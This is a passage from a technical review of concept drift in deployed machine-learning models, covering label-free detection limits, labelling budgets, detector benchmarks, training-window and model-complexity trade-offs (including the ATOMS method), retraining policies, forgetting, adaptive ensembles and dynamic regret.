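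*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) offers a simpler check that uses a small labelled sample of new cases. The check weights the old prediction errors to match the new inputs, then compares their distribution with that of the new errors. As with WATCH, a difference means either that the relation has changed or that the weights are wrong.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

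All these methods need outcomes from the new distribution. Without any, no method can reliably detect posterior drift, and the proof is short.

Suppose the input X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and in the training data the outcome was "yes" whenever X was above zero. This is still true in world A, but in world B the outcome is now "yes" whenever X is below zero. Although the inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, a perfect model of the old data is always right in world A and always wrong in world B.

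A monitor without new outcomes is a rule that turns the old data, the new inputs and perhaps some random numbers into a decision to raise an alarm or not. All of these have the same distribution in both worlds, so

P(alarm in world A) = P(alarm in world B).

If the monitor raises a false alarm 1% of the time in world A, it detects the complete reversal in world B only 1% of the time. Collecting more inputs does not help, because the two rates are equal for any number of inputs. Monitoring the model's predictions or confidence does not help either, because a fixed model calculates both from the inputs. The same argument applies to any milder change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged.

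*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in practice. When only P(Y|X) changed, none of the paper's label-free measures moved in any time window of either application tested.

The proof assumes that none of the monitor's data depends on the new outcomes. A missed first payment would violate this assumption, because it carries information about whether the borrower will default. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* similarly proposes using returns from the part of the forecast period that has already passed.

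### What unlabelled data can still reveal

Input monitors can detect covariate shift, and they can also warn of posterior drift if the two tend to occur together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes unsupervised drift detectors as working on the assumption that they do. This assumption is reasonable for spam, where new tricks usually change the messages too. It fails when a changed rule affects people whose records look the same as before, as when Medicare stopped paying for inpatient consultations.

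Some monitors track only the inputs that matter most to the model. MD3, from *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), tracks the share of cases about which a classifier is uncertain. It gave far fewer false alarms than monitors of all the inputs, but it relies on harmful drift moving cases into the uncertain region, so it misses changes in the outcome for cases about which the classifier is confident.

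Other methods try to estimate the model's new accuracy, for example by reweighting the old errors to match the new inputs. This assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. For the bank whose applicants became mostly self-employed, reweighting gives an expected error rate of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. The actual rate was 42%, because P(Y|X) had changed too.

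*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy on new cases from the model's confidence. If a model was right on 90% of old cases, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of old cases exceeded. If only 80% of new cases exceed that level, it predicts an accuracy of 80%. On image datasets with many kinds of shift, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy as before, which is false in world B, where it would predict 100% accuracy for a model that is always wrong.

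A third approach compares models with each other. *STUDD* (2021) trains a second model to imitate the first and raises an alarm when the imitation gets worse, which suggests that the inputs have become unfamiliar. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, with guarantees under certain assumptions. As with Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound, agreement between the models is reassuring only if the relation between inputs and targets has not changed.

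### How many labels are enough?

A modest number of outcomes can break the deadlock. Suppose a model was right 90% of the time, and an analyst checks a random sample of new cases once. If the new accuracy is a₁, the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% false-alarm rate, is about

n = [(1.645·√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842·√(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (0.9 − a₁)]².

| New accuracy | Labels needed |
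|---|---|
| 88% | 1,470 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 80% | 70 |
| 70% | 20 |

Halving the fall multiplies the number of labels by about four. Constant checking takes more labels than a single planned test.

A small fall in overall accuracy can hide severe drift in a small group. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% in a group that makes up one in 20 cases and stays at 90% for the rest, overall accuracy is 88%, and an analyst needs about 1,470 random labels to detect the fall. Eight labels from the affected group would be enough if the analyst raises an alarm when the model gets three or more wrong. It is therefore worth sampling separately from groups in which drift is likely, though testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm.

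Late labels delay the detection of drift. In the Brazilian credit data, the outcome is whether a borrower pays late within the next three months, so a change in February is fully visible only in May. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a week would by then have made about 13,000 using the old model. Early labels can also mislead, because a default is known as soon as it happens while a loan counts as good only at the end of the period. Comparing new loans with earlier loans at the same age avoids mistaking the resulting excess of defaults for drift.

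Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small labelling budget with the help of a second model. This model guesses the outcomes of unlabelled cases, and the few true labels serve to correct its average error:

estimated risk = η × (risk on unlabelled cases, using guesses) + (true risk on labelled cases) − η × (risk on labelled cases, using guesses).

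On average the two terms with η cancel, so bad guesses do not bias the estimate. Good guesses reduce its variance, so the same kind of test that Podkopaev and Ramdas use can raise an alarm earlier.

At each step, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the average risk passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method, which uses both kinds of case, raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version with labels alone did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm. When a small language model began to receive harder questions, the new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only version at about step 530. The new method was modestly faster in both tests, and the default settings allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%.

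Both experiments changed the inputs, so neither tests the method under pure posterior drift. There, the second model may have learned the same outdated relation, and its guesses would then be a poor guide to the true errors. Zhang and colleagues set η according to how closely the guesses and the true errors have recently moved together, so in that case η should fall towards zero and the monitor should rely on the true labels. However, in simulations with fixed inputs and a changed relation, *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) found that predictions for unlabelled cases made a test more powerful.

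Another way to save labels is to request them only after a label-free warning, as *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) does. The requested labels filter out false alarms, but the warning may never come if the inputs stay the same. Continuously checking a small random sample takes more labels but can detect drift even in that case.

### How well do detectors perform?

Detectors are hard to score on real data because nobody knows exactly when the relation changed. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) solve this by adding drift to real data. They shuffle each dataset to remove any existing drift, then alter all cases after a random point. One of their four alterations gives every case of one class the label of another and leaves the inputs unchanged, which is pure posterior drift.

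The experiments covered 14 detectors and seven datasets, with 50 runs for each dataset and type of drift. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a set number of cases of the change, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. For gradual drift, the limit ran from the end of the transition. The table gives average results for swapped labels, including the two components of F1, recall (here the share of drifts detected) and precision (the share of alarms that were correct).

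| Detector | F1, sudden | Recall, sudden | Precision, gradual | Recall, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| ABCD, on errors | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| GMA | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ABCD, on inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

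The two best detectors, SEED and STEPD, compare recent errors with earlier ones. They still missed about 40% of sudden changes, and over three quarters of their alarms under gradual drift were false. GMA, which tracks a moving average of the errors, detected every drift only because it raised alarms almost constantly.

The last row illustrates the two-worlds argument. The same detector had an F1 of 0.98, the best of all 14, when Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled the order of the input columns, but it scored zero when they swapped labels and left the inputs alone.

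These scores are probably lower than they would be for a fixed model, because the classifier in this benchmark keeps learning from new labels and its error rate starts to recover while the detector is still accumulating evidence. But every label arrives immediately, which makes detection easier than in most applications.

In experiments by Cerqueira and colleagues on electricity data with swapped labels, Page–Hinkley had an F1 of 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree but 0.78 with the OzaBoost classifier, level with STEPD. These results cast doubt on their conclusions that Page–Hinkley is ineffective whatever its settings and that detectors rank much the same with different classifiers.

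Iovine and colleagues also rate Page–Hinkley more favourably. In their comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets, it was slow but gave few false alarms, and its overall score was competitive. ADWIN ranked first for detecting drifts, but both it and SEED were prone to false alarms. They left every detector at its default settings, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each one on other datasets. They also monitored a simple classifier that remembers only a fixed number of recent cases. In both benchmarks, gradual drift was harder to detect than sudden drift, but the best detector differed. Someone choosing a detector for a particular model can repeat the label-swapping experiment with that model and its past data.

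## How much history should be used, and how complex should the model be?

After a detector raises an alarm, an analyst has to decide how much of the old data to keep. If the relation drifts steadily, no date clearly separates useful data from outdated data. Each extra month of history makes the estimates less noisy but adds data from a relation less like the current one. The choice of training window also depends on the model, because a complex model needs more data than a simple one and so must be trained on a longer history.

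### Early theory of a moving relation

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, asked how much a target can change between examples before a learner loses track of it. In their model, the inputs always follow the same distribution, and the correct yes/no answer is an exact function of the input. From one example to the next, this function can change for at most a share Δ of the inputs. This is posterior drift in the strict sense, without noise. Their method picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the latest m examples and ignores everything older.

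Helmbold and Long measured complexity by the VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the models in a class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with p input variables and an intercept, v is p + 1. Roughly, a model fitted to m noise-free examples has an error of v/m, and drift of Δ per example adds up to mΔ over the window. The best window makes these two equal, at m = √(v/Δ), which gives an error of about √(vΔ). With v = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window is about 1,000 examples and the error about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also proved that for linear classifiers no algorithm can do much better, even with unlimited computing power.

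In 1992 Bartlett proposed a more general model, in which the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes drifts and the outcomes can be noisy. With noise, the estimation error falls only as √(v/m), so the best window is of order (v/Δ²)^(1/3) and the excess error is of order (vΔ)^(1/3). Mohri and Muñoz Medina report in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) that Long showed this rate is achievable, and that Barve and Long showed it is the best possible. In the same example, the window grows to about 4,600 examples and the error to about 5%. To halve the error, drift must be eight times slower, compared with four times slower without noise.

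*Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) set separate limits on how fast the inputs and the relation could change, and gave an algorithm within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina tightened the general bounds by measuring drift with the discrepancy, which is the largest change in expected loss for any model in the class. Changes in the data that leave every model's expected loss the same therefore don't loosen the bounds. They also defined a version that an analyst can estimate from inputs alone, but it doesn't detect posterior drift when the input distribution stays the same.

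### Old data after a sudden break

When a relation changes abruptly, forecasters usually discard everything from before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this can be a mistake. Suppose a linear model has one normally distributed input with variance one, and the noise variance is the same before and after the break. If the analyst fits the model to n₁ old and n₂ new observations, n in total, their formula gives

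excess risk = d·n₁(n₁ + 2)/(n(n + 2)) + σ²/(n − 2).

The first term is the squared bias from the old relation and the second is estimation noise. The table gives the excess risk for 20 new observations and σ² = 1.

| Old observations added | Small break (d = 0.04) | Larger break (d = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| 40 | 0.035 | 0.130 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.241 |

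Using twice as many old observations as new ones cuts the excess risk by over a third after the small break, but after the larger break it is hardly worth adding any old observations. Old data are also more useful when the noise increases at the break, because the old observations are then more precise.

These results assume that the inputs are independent of the noise in every period, which is false when past outcomes are among the inputs. They also assume that the analyst knows when the break happened and how large it was. In practice, both are hard to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore suggest keeping the latest observations for testing and choosing the window that forecasts them best, or averaging the forecasts from windows of many lengths. They expect a single window to work well after a large, clear break and averaging to work better after small ones. (Forecasters can also give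 older data gradually less weight.)

### Finding a window without knowing the drift rate

The early theory also requires the drift rate Δ, which nobody knows. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed this requirement. Their algorithm starts with the latest observation and repeatedly tries to double the window. At each window size r, it compares every model's average loss on the latest r observations with its average loss on the latest 2r. If no model's two averages differ by more than 4S, where S is a limit on the sampling error, the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise it stops at r.

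Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the error bound for the best window, even though the algorithm never estimates the drift. But the constants in the proof make the algorithm slow to react. Even if S were as small as 1/√r, it would be 0.05 at r = 400, and the algorithm would stop only if some model's error rate differed by 20 percentage points between the latest 400 cases and the latest 800. Because the 800 include the 400, the newer and older halves would have to differ by 40 points. The algorithm also has to find the model with the largest difference. Mazzetto and Upfal show how to do this for yes/no classification and linear regression, but it may be difficult for other model classes.

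### Three sources of error

In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, which they revised in August 2026, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat the window and the model class as one choice. They assume that outcomes and predictions never exceed M in size. For a model fitted to n observations from a window of past periods, they prove that with probability at least 1 − α, and up to a constant factor,

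excess risk ≤ misspecification + M²·(R + log(1/α)/n) + M²·max TV.

- **Misspecification** is the excess risk of the best model in the class under the current relation. A richer class reduces it.
- **Statistical uncertainty** is the middle term. R measures how easily the class fits random noise, and for a linear model with p inputs it is at most a constant times p/n. A richer class increases it and more data reduce it.
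- **Non-stationarity** is the last term. It is the largest total variation distance between the current distribution and that of any period in the window, so a longer window can only increase it.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the inputs stay the same and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 for every input, the distance is 0.5. If a bank's share of self-employed applicants rises from 20% to 80% and the relation between inputs and targets stays the same, the distance is 0.6. The bound therefore doesn't distinguish posterior drift from covariate shift.

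A refined version in the paper's appendix separates posterior drift from the change in inputs. It measures posterior drift by the average squared difference between the old and new regression functions over the current inputs, which equals the drift size d in the simplest linear case. Another term measures how much the change in inputs can alter a model's average squared error.

Capponi and colleagues also prove that the excess risk from non-stationarity is unavoidable in the worst case. Their proof resembles the argument that nobody can detect posterior drift from inputs alone. Suppose a rare type of input, with probability V, always had an outcome of 0 in the past but now has either always 1 or always −1. The training data are the same in both cases, so any prediction for this type has a squared error of at least 1 in one of them. The excess risk is then at least V, which is also the total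 variation distance. However, the statistical term in the lower bound is only 1/n, whatever the model class, so the lower bound does not show that the upper bound is tight for complex models.

### When does the simpler model win?

Capponi and colleagues give an example with one observation per period and an input spread evenly between 0 and 1. The regression function is

m(x) = c·x + γ·sin(2πx),

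and the slope c changes by η each period. A linear model can't fit the wave, whose height is γ. A kernel class, which contains smooth curves of many shapes, can fit it but needs more data. The table shows the terms of the bound for a window of k periods, ignoring constants, and the best window for η = 0.0001.

| | Linear class | Kernel class |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | γ² | 0 |
| Statistical uncertainty | 1/k | k^(−2/3) |
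| Non-stationarity | kη | kη |
| Order of the best window | η^(−1/2) | η^(−3/5) |
| Best window for η = 0.0001 | 100 periods | 251 periods |
| Error bound for η = 0.0001 | γ² + 0.010 | 0.025 |

The linear class has the smaller bound if γ is less than about 0.12. With γ = 0.1, its bound is 0.020, compared with 0.025 for the kernel class. If drift is a hundred times slower, the best windows grow to about 1,000 and 4,000 periods, and the kernel class has the smaller bound, at 0.004 compared with 0.011. So the claim by Kelly and colleagues that larger models predict returns better could hold in calm periods but fail in turbulent ones.

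These windows minimise a bound that overstates the error from slow drift. Over k periods, the slope changes by at most kη, which adds an error of order (kη)² rather than kη. If the bound uses (kη)², the best windows for η = 0.0001 are about 460 periods for the linear class and 1,000 for the kernel class. The error bounds fall to γ² + 0.002 for the linear class and 0.010 for the kernel class. The kernel class now has a slightly lower error bound when γ = 0.1, but the linear class has the lower one when γ = 0.05, with either version of the bound.

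This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns a large change in a rare type of input, whereas the change in the example is small and affects almost every input. An analyst can rely on the general conclusion that faster drift favours shorter windows and simpler models, but shouldn't use these formulas to choose a window length.

### How ATOMS chooses a model

For actual data, Capponi and colleagues propose a procedure called ATOMS (Adaptive Tournament Model Selection). It trains many candidate models of different types on windows of different lengths, and uses validation data, which it keeps out of training, to choose among them. Old validation data can mislead for the same reason as old training data, so ATOMS decides separately for each pair of models how far to look back:

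1. For each validation observation, subtract model B's squared error from model A's.
2. Average these differences over the latest month, the latest two months, and so on back to the start. Each average estimates the current gap between the models.
3. For each look-back window, calculate the cost of limited data, a margin for sampling error that shrinks as observations accumulate.
4. Calculate the cost of stale data by comparing the window's average with that of every shorter window. Subtract both sampling margins from each difference. The cost is the largest remainder, or zero if none is positive.
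5. Choose the window with the smallest sum of the two costs, and pick the model with the lower average error in that window.

The table shows the calculation for three look-back windows with invented numbers. A negative gap means that model A is better.

| Look-back | Average gap | Cost of limited data | Cost of stale data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 24 months | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
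| 96 months | +0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The 24-month average differs from the 6-month average by only 0.1, which sampling error can easily explain. The 96-month average differs from the 24-month average by 0.7, and 0.4 remains after subtracting the margins of 0.1 and 0.2. ATOMS therefore uses the 24-month window and picks model A, whereas it would have picked model B with the longest window. Comparing models in pairs also removes some noise, because a turbulent day raises both models' errors and much of that increase cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

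ATOMS then extends this to all the candidates with a tournament. It draws one candidate at random and compares it with every other. Those that beat it go on to the next round, and if none does, it wins. The expected number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

Capponi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the winner's excess risk is at most a constant times that of the best candidate, plus a term for the comparison. This term is M² times a logarithmic factor times the smallest sum, over all look-back windows, of the window's largest total variation distance and one over its number of validation observations. With 168 candidates, 300 months and a 10% chance of failure, the logarithm is about 13. The guarantee therefore describes how the error behaves as data accumulate, but is too loose to predict the error in a particular application.

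ATOMS builds on *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024), which introduced the adaptive look-back window and combined it with a single-elimination tournament. The 2024 paper's analysis of the comparison assumes a fixed input distribution, so it covers only posterior drift in the strict sense. Capponi and colleagues allow both the input distribution and the relation between inputs and targets to change, and their tournament avoids an extra logarithmic factor in the error bound. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses training data for one model class, whereas the two tournament methods compare fitted models. They can therefore handle random forests and other models whose whole class would be hard to search.

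### Seventeen industry portfolios

Capponi and colleagues compared three models of the returns on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. In each of three recessions, ridge regression on the latest 64 months beat a random forest trained on all past data in more than half the industries. Those two models differ in both type and training window. But in some years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, a forest trained on 64 months also beat one trained on the full history in at least half the industries.

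They then tested ATOMS with 129 predictors. They used ridge regression, two other penalised linear methods and random forests, with 28 combinations of settings in total. Training each combination on windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months and on the full history gave up to 168 candidate models per industry. The main alternatives to ATOMS chose from the same candidates using a fixed look-back window. The table gives the average R² against the zero forecast.

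| Method | January 1990 – November 2016 | June – October 1990 | May – October 2001 | November 2007 – June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| 32-month look-back | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| 128-month look-back | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Full look-back | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation on 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
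| Model with two regimes | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

Over the whole period, ATOMS explained 0.6 percentage points more of the variation in returns than the best fixed look-back, which made its R² 14% higher. It also came first in every column. The strongest argument for an adaptive method is that the best fixed look-back was different in each recession, so an analyst couldn't have known in advance which one to use.

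Short look-back windows were not always best in a recession. Capponi and colleagues suggest that crisis data are noisy, and that a long history may include an earlier crisis that resembles the current one more than the calm period just before it does. Their error bound can't reflect this benefit, because its last term depends only on the period in the window that differs most from the present.

### How much did adaptation contribute?

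The abstract reports large gains during recessions, but in 2001 and 2007–2009 ATOMS was only 0.002 ahead of the best fixed look-back. The clearest gain was in 1990, over five months of returns on portfolios that tend to move together. The data begin in September 1987, so the full look-back covered only 33 months in June 1990. The 32-month look-back therefore left out only one to five months of the available data, from around the stock market crash of October 1987. Leaving out these unusual months may have helped, but the 1990 result is weak evidence about whether long or short histories work better.

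ATOMS's positive R² in 1990 also depends on the benchmark. It was −0.019 when measured against the average return in the evaluation period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. ATOMS still had the highest R² against this benchmark, both in 1990 and over the whole period.

How much ATOMS improves investment performance depends on how an investor uses its forecasts. In portfolios that weigh expected return against risk, ATOMS had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33, against 0.30 for the best fixed look-back. When positions depended only on whether the forecast was positive or negative, the ratios were 0.359 and 0.354. The tables give no standard errors for these differences. Trading costs hardly affect the figures, because the assumed cost is only about 0.02% a year at ATOMS's turnover in the first type of portfolio. A cost of 0.04% of the amount traded would come to nearly 6% a year.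 ATOMS traded less than the fixed look-backs, so higher costs would probably not reverse its lead.

The theory also assumes that observations are independent, both within a month and between months, but returns are not, since turbulent days tend to cluster. If each group of four observations carried only as much information as one, the true sampling error would be twice what the formula gives. Some noise would then look like a change in the relation, and ATOMS would use too little history. Capponi and colleagues show that their results still hold if the data are independent given a hidden state of the market. They leave other kinds of dependence to future work.

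The implementation also departs from the theory. The constant in the sampling margin should cover the largest possible return, but a few extreme days would then make the margin too wide to be useful. Capponi and colleagues set the constant to about a hundredth of the value implied by the largest return before 1990. Doubling or halving it hardly changed the results, but the formal guarantee does not apply to a constant this small.

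Their data split may also hide some drift. In each month, they randomly assigned 80% of the trading days to training and 20% to validation. A model trained on the latest month is therefore tested partly on other days of that month, when the relation was probably much the same, although its task is to predict the next month. This could favour models with short training windows. Validating each model only on months after its training window would be a stricter test, but the model could then not be trained on the newest data.

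## How do continuously updated models follow a changing relation?

The operator also has to decide when to update a model in constant use. The main options are to retrain on a fixed schedule, retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm, or adjust the model after every observation.

### Schedules, alarms and constant updates

Retraining on a schedule needs labels only for each new training set. Retraining after alarms also needs a steady supply of labels between retrainings, to monitor the model's errors, but it saves computation while the relation is stable. Updating after every observation needs a label for each one, preferably right away, though each update takes little computation if the model is simple.

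*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) compares the cost of retraining with the cost of errors, using a forecast of the model's future performance. For example, if retraining costs $500, each error costs $2 and the model will make 10,000 predictions before the next decision, retraining saves money only if it lowers the error rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) also considers energy use.

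*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the options in 3,933 simulated runs with a linear classifier. In the artificial streams of 10,000 cases, drift began halfway through, and the model could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives the average accuracy after drift began for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
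| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Alarm at an error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

When the model also updated after every case, its average accuracy was about 77% under every policy, including no retraining. This result assumes each label arrives immediately.

Dasari recommends retraining on a schedule when a model can't update constantly, but the comparison with error-triggered retraining used too low a threshold. Retraining began when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%, and the normal rate was about 24%. The standard error of a rate over 200 cases is 3 points, so chance alone would often trigger retraining. When retraining was fast, false alarms used up the whole retraining budget before the drift began. When training and deployment took 520 steps, during which no other retraining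 could start, accuracy after sudden drift was 71.7% instead of 49.3%, about as high as with a schedule. A minimum gap between retrainings would probably have the same effect.

Slow deployment can also disrupt a retraining schedule. If retraining is due every 500 steps but takes 520, the operator has to skip every second run.

### Exponential forgetting

A model that updates constantly also needs a way to forget. The simplest is to multiply the weight of every past observation by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, at each step. For an average, this gives the update

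new estimate = λ · old estimate + (1 − λ) · new observation,

so an observation that is k steps old has weight (1 − λ)λᵏ.

Suppose the true mean rises by δ per step and the noise has variance 1. The variance of the estimate is the sum of the squared weights:

(1 − λ)²(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) = (1 − λ)²/(1 − λ²) = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

The average age of the observations is λ/(1 − λ) steps, so the estimate lags behind the true mean by δλ/(1 − λ). The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this lag. The table shows the result for δ = 0.01. In the last column, the mean moves up or down at random by 0.01 per step.

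| λ | Variance | Lag | Squared error, steady rise | Squared error, random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.09 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| 0.93 | 0.036 | 0.13 | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.013 |

For the steady rise, a factor λ of about 0.93 is best. When drift is slow, the best value of 1 − λ is roughly (4δ²)^(1/3), so drift one-eighth as fast reduces the smallest achievable error to about a quarter. If the steps are random, they partly cancel out, and 0.98 is the best of the three factors. The best factor therefore depends on both the speed of the drift and whether it keeps its direction.

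In regression, the analyst applies the same weights to the squared errors. At λ = 0.93, the average above is as noisy as a plain average of 28 observations, which is very few for a regression with 20 coefficients. Complex models therefore need a λ closer to 1, just as they need longer training windows.

### Ensembles that change their members

An ensemble doesn't have to rely on a single forgetting rate, because its members can learn from different stretches of history. In Dynamic Weighted Majority, which J. Zico Kolter and Marcus Maloof described in 2007, every member learns from each new case and starts with a weight of 1. At regular intervals, the algorithm does the following:

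1. Multiply the weight of each member that got the current case wrong by a constant, usually one half.
2. Rescale the weights so that the largest is 1, and remove members whose weight is very small.
3. If the weighted vote of the ensemble was wrong, add a new, untrained member.

A member that makes three more errors than another at these checks has one eighth of the other's weight, so members that learned an outdated relation soon lose their influence.

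Learn++.NSE, which Ryan Elwell and Robi Polikar published in 2011, trains one new ensemble member on each batch of data and leaves the old members unchanged. It weights each member by ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the member's error rate, averaged over batches with more weight on recent ones. An error rate of 10% gives a weight of 2.2, 40% gives 0.4, and 50% gives zero. The algorithm keeps members with zero weight, so they can regain influence if an old relation returns, but the ensemble grows with every batch.

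Adaptive Random Forest (2017) gives each of its decision trees a separate ADWIN detector. When a tree's detector gives a warning, the forest starts training a new tree in the background. If the detector then confirms the drift, the new tree replaces the old one.

Replacing trees may matter less than this design suggests. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) switched on the forest's adaptation mechanisms one at a time after a sudden change. Ordinary updates to the leaves of existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in extra error, and the first tree replacement accounted for 0.7%. However, the drift they tested only moved the boundary between the classes, so much of each old tree remained useful. Replacement may matter more when a relation reverses.

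*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) compared the adaptive forest with ordinary random forests retrained from scratch at regular intervals. The table shows accuracy on four of the paper's 11 real streams.

| Stream | Adaptive, updated every case | Adaptive, updated in batches | Retrained on recent data | Retrained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 88.3% | 81.1% | 81.9% | 78.2% |
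| Insects, sudden change | 71.4% | 66.7% | 69.8% | 63.2% |
| Weather | 78.1% | 77.2% | 72.1% | 79.1% |
| Buildings in Venice | 72.8% | 63.3% | 80.3% | 81.3% |

When the adaptive forest updated after every case, it beat the forest retrained on the full history on six of the 11 streams, but on only three when it updated in batches. Much of its advantage therefore came from using labels sooner. Discarding old data helped the retrained forests on only three streams, though on most streams the forest retrained on recent data had just 50 training cases, too few for a fair test.

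### Dynamic regret

Online learning theory can guarantee performance without assuming that the data follow a fixed distribution. At each step t, the learner chooses parameters xₜ and then suffers a loss fₜ(xₜ). Dynamic regret compares the total loss over T steps with that of a changing sequence of parameters uₜ:

R = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(uₜ).

If R grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss approaches that of the sequence uₜ or falls below it. Ordinary, or static, regret is the special case in which all the uₜ are equal, so the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls guarantees on dynamic regret strictly stronger than static ones.

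The regret a learner can guarantee depends on the total distance the sequence moves, its path length P = Σ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) proves that for convex losses no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(T(1 + P)). Martin Zinkevich's 2003 analysis of gradient descent had given an upper bound of order √T · (1 + P). With T = 10,000 and P = 99, ignoring constants, the lower bound is 0.1 per step and Zinkevich's upper bound is 1 per step.

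The Ader algorithm achieves the lower rate without needing P in advance. It runs several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before, and averages their parameters, giving more weight to those with smaller past losses. It uses a range of step sizes because small steps work better when the relation is stable and large steps when it is changing. Eight copies are enough for 10,000 steps.

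Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, measure change by V, the sum of the largest changes in the loss function from each step to the next. They prove that a learner can guarantee an average regret that goes to zero only if V grows more slowly than the number of steps T. When a mean rises by 0.01 at every step, the total change grows in proportion to T, which is why no forgetting factor could bring the error in the example to zero. If a relation changes only ten times, the stable stretches get longer as T grows, and the average regret can go to zero.

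This theory also covers forgetting factors. *Trading-Off Static and Dynamic Regret in Online Least-Squares and Beyond* (2019) shows that least squares with a factor tuned to the path length P has regret of order √(TP), or log T if that is larger. It also gives a method that combines several learners and needs no knowledge of the path length. Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2024), in *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting*, remove the need for any prior knowledge of the data. *When Is Tracking Affordable?* (2026) considers a learner whose parameters may move only a limited total distance, which matters if changing a model requires substantial resources.

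### Learning from simulated drift

The methods described so far react to drift after it has affected some outcomes. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, by Helli and colleagues, is instead designed to predict how the relation will continue to change. It builds on TabPFN, a transformer that takes a whole labelled table as input and predicts the outcomes of new rows by in-context learning.

TabPFN is a network trained on artificial tables. Each table comes from a random causal model, in which every variable is a function of some of the others plus noise. Some variables serve as inputs and one as the outcome. For the drift-resilient version, Helli and colleagues added a second random causal model, which takes the time period as its input and alters a few connections in the first. The network learns to predict outcomes in later periods from labelled rows in earlier ones. After training on about 31 million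 such tables, it can look for similar patterns of change in a real table with dated rows.

They tested it on later periods of 18 datasets, without giving it any outcomes from those periods:

| Datasets | Measure | Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 artificial | Accuracy | 75.4% | 66.5% |
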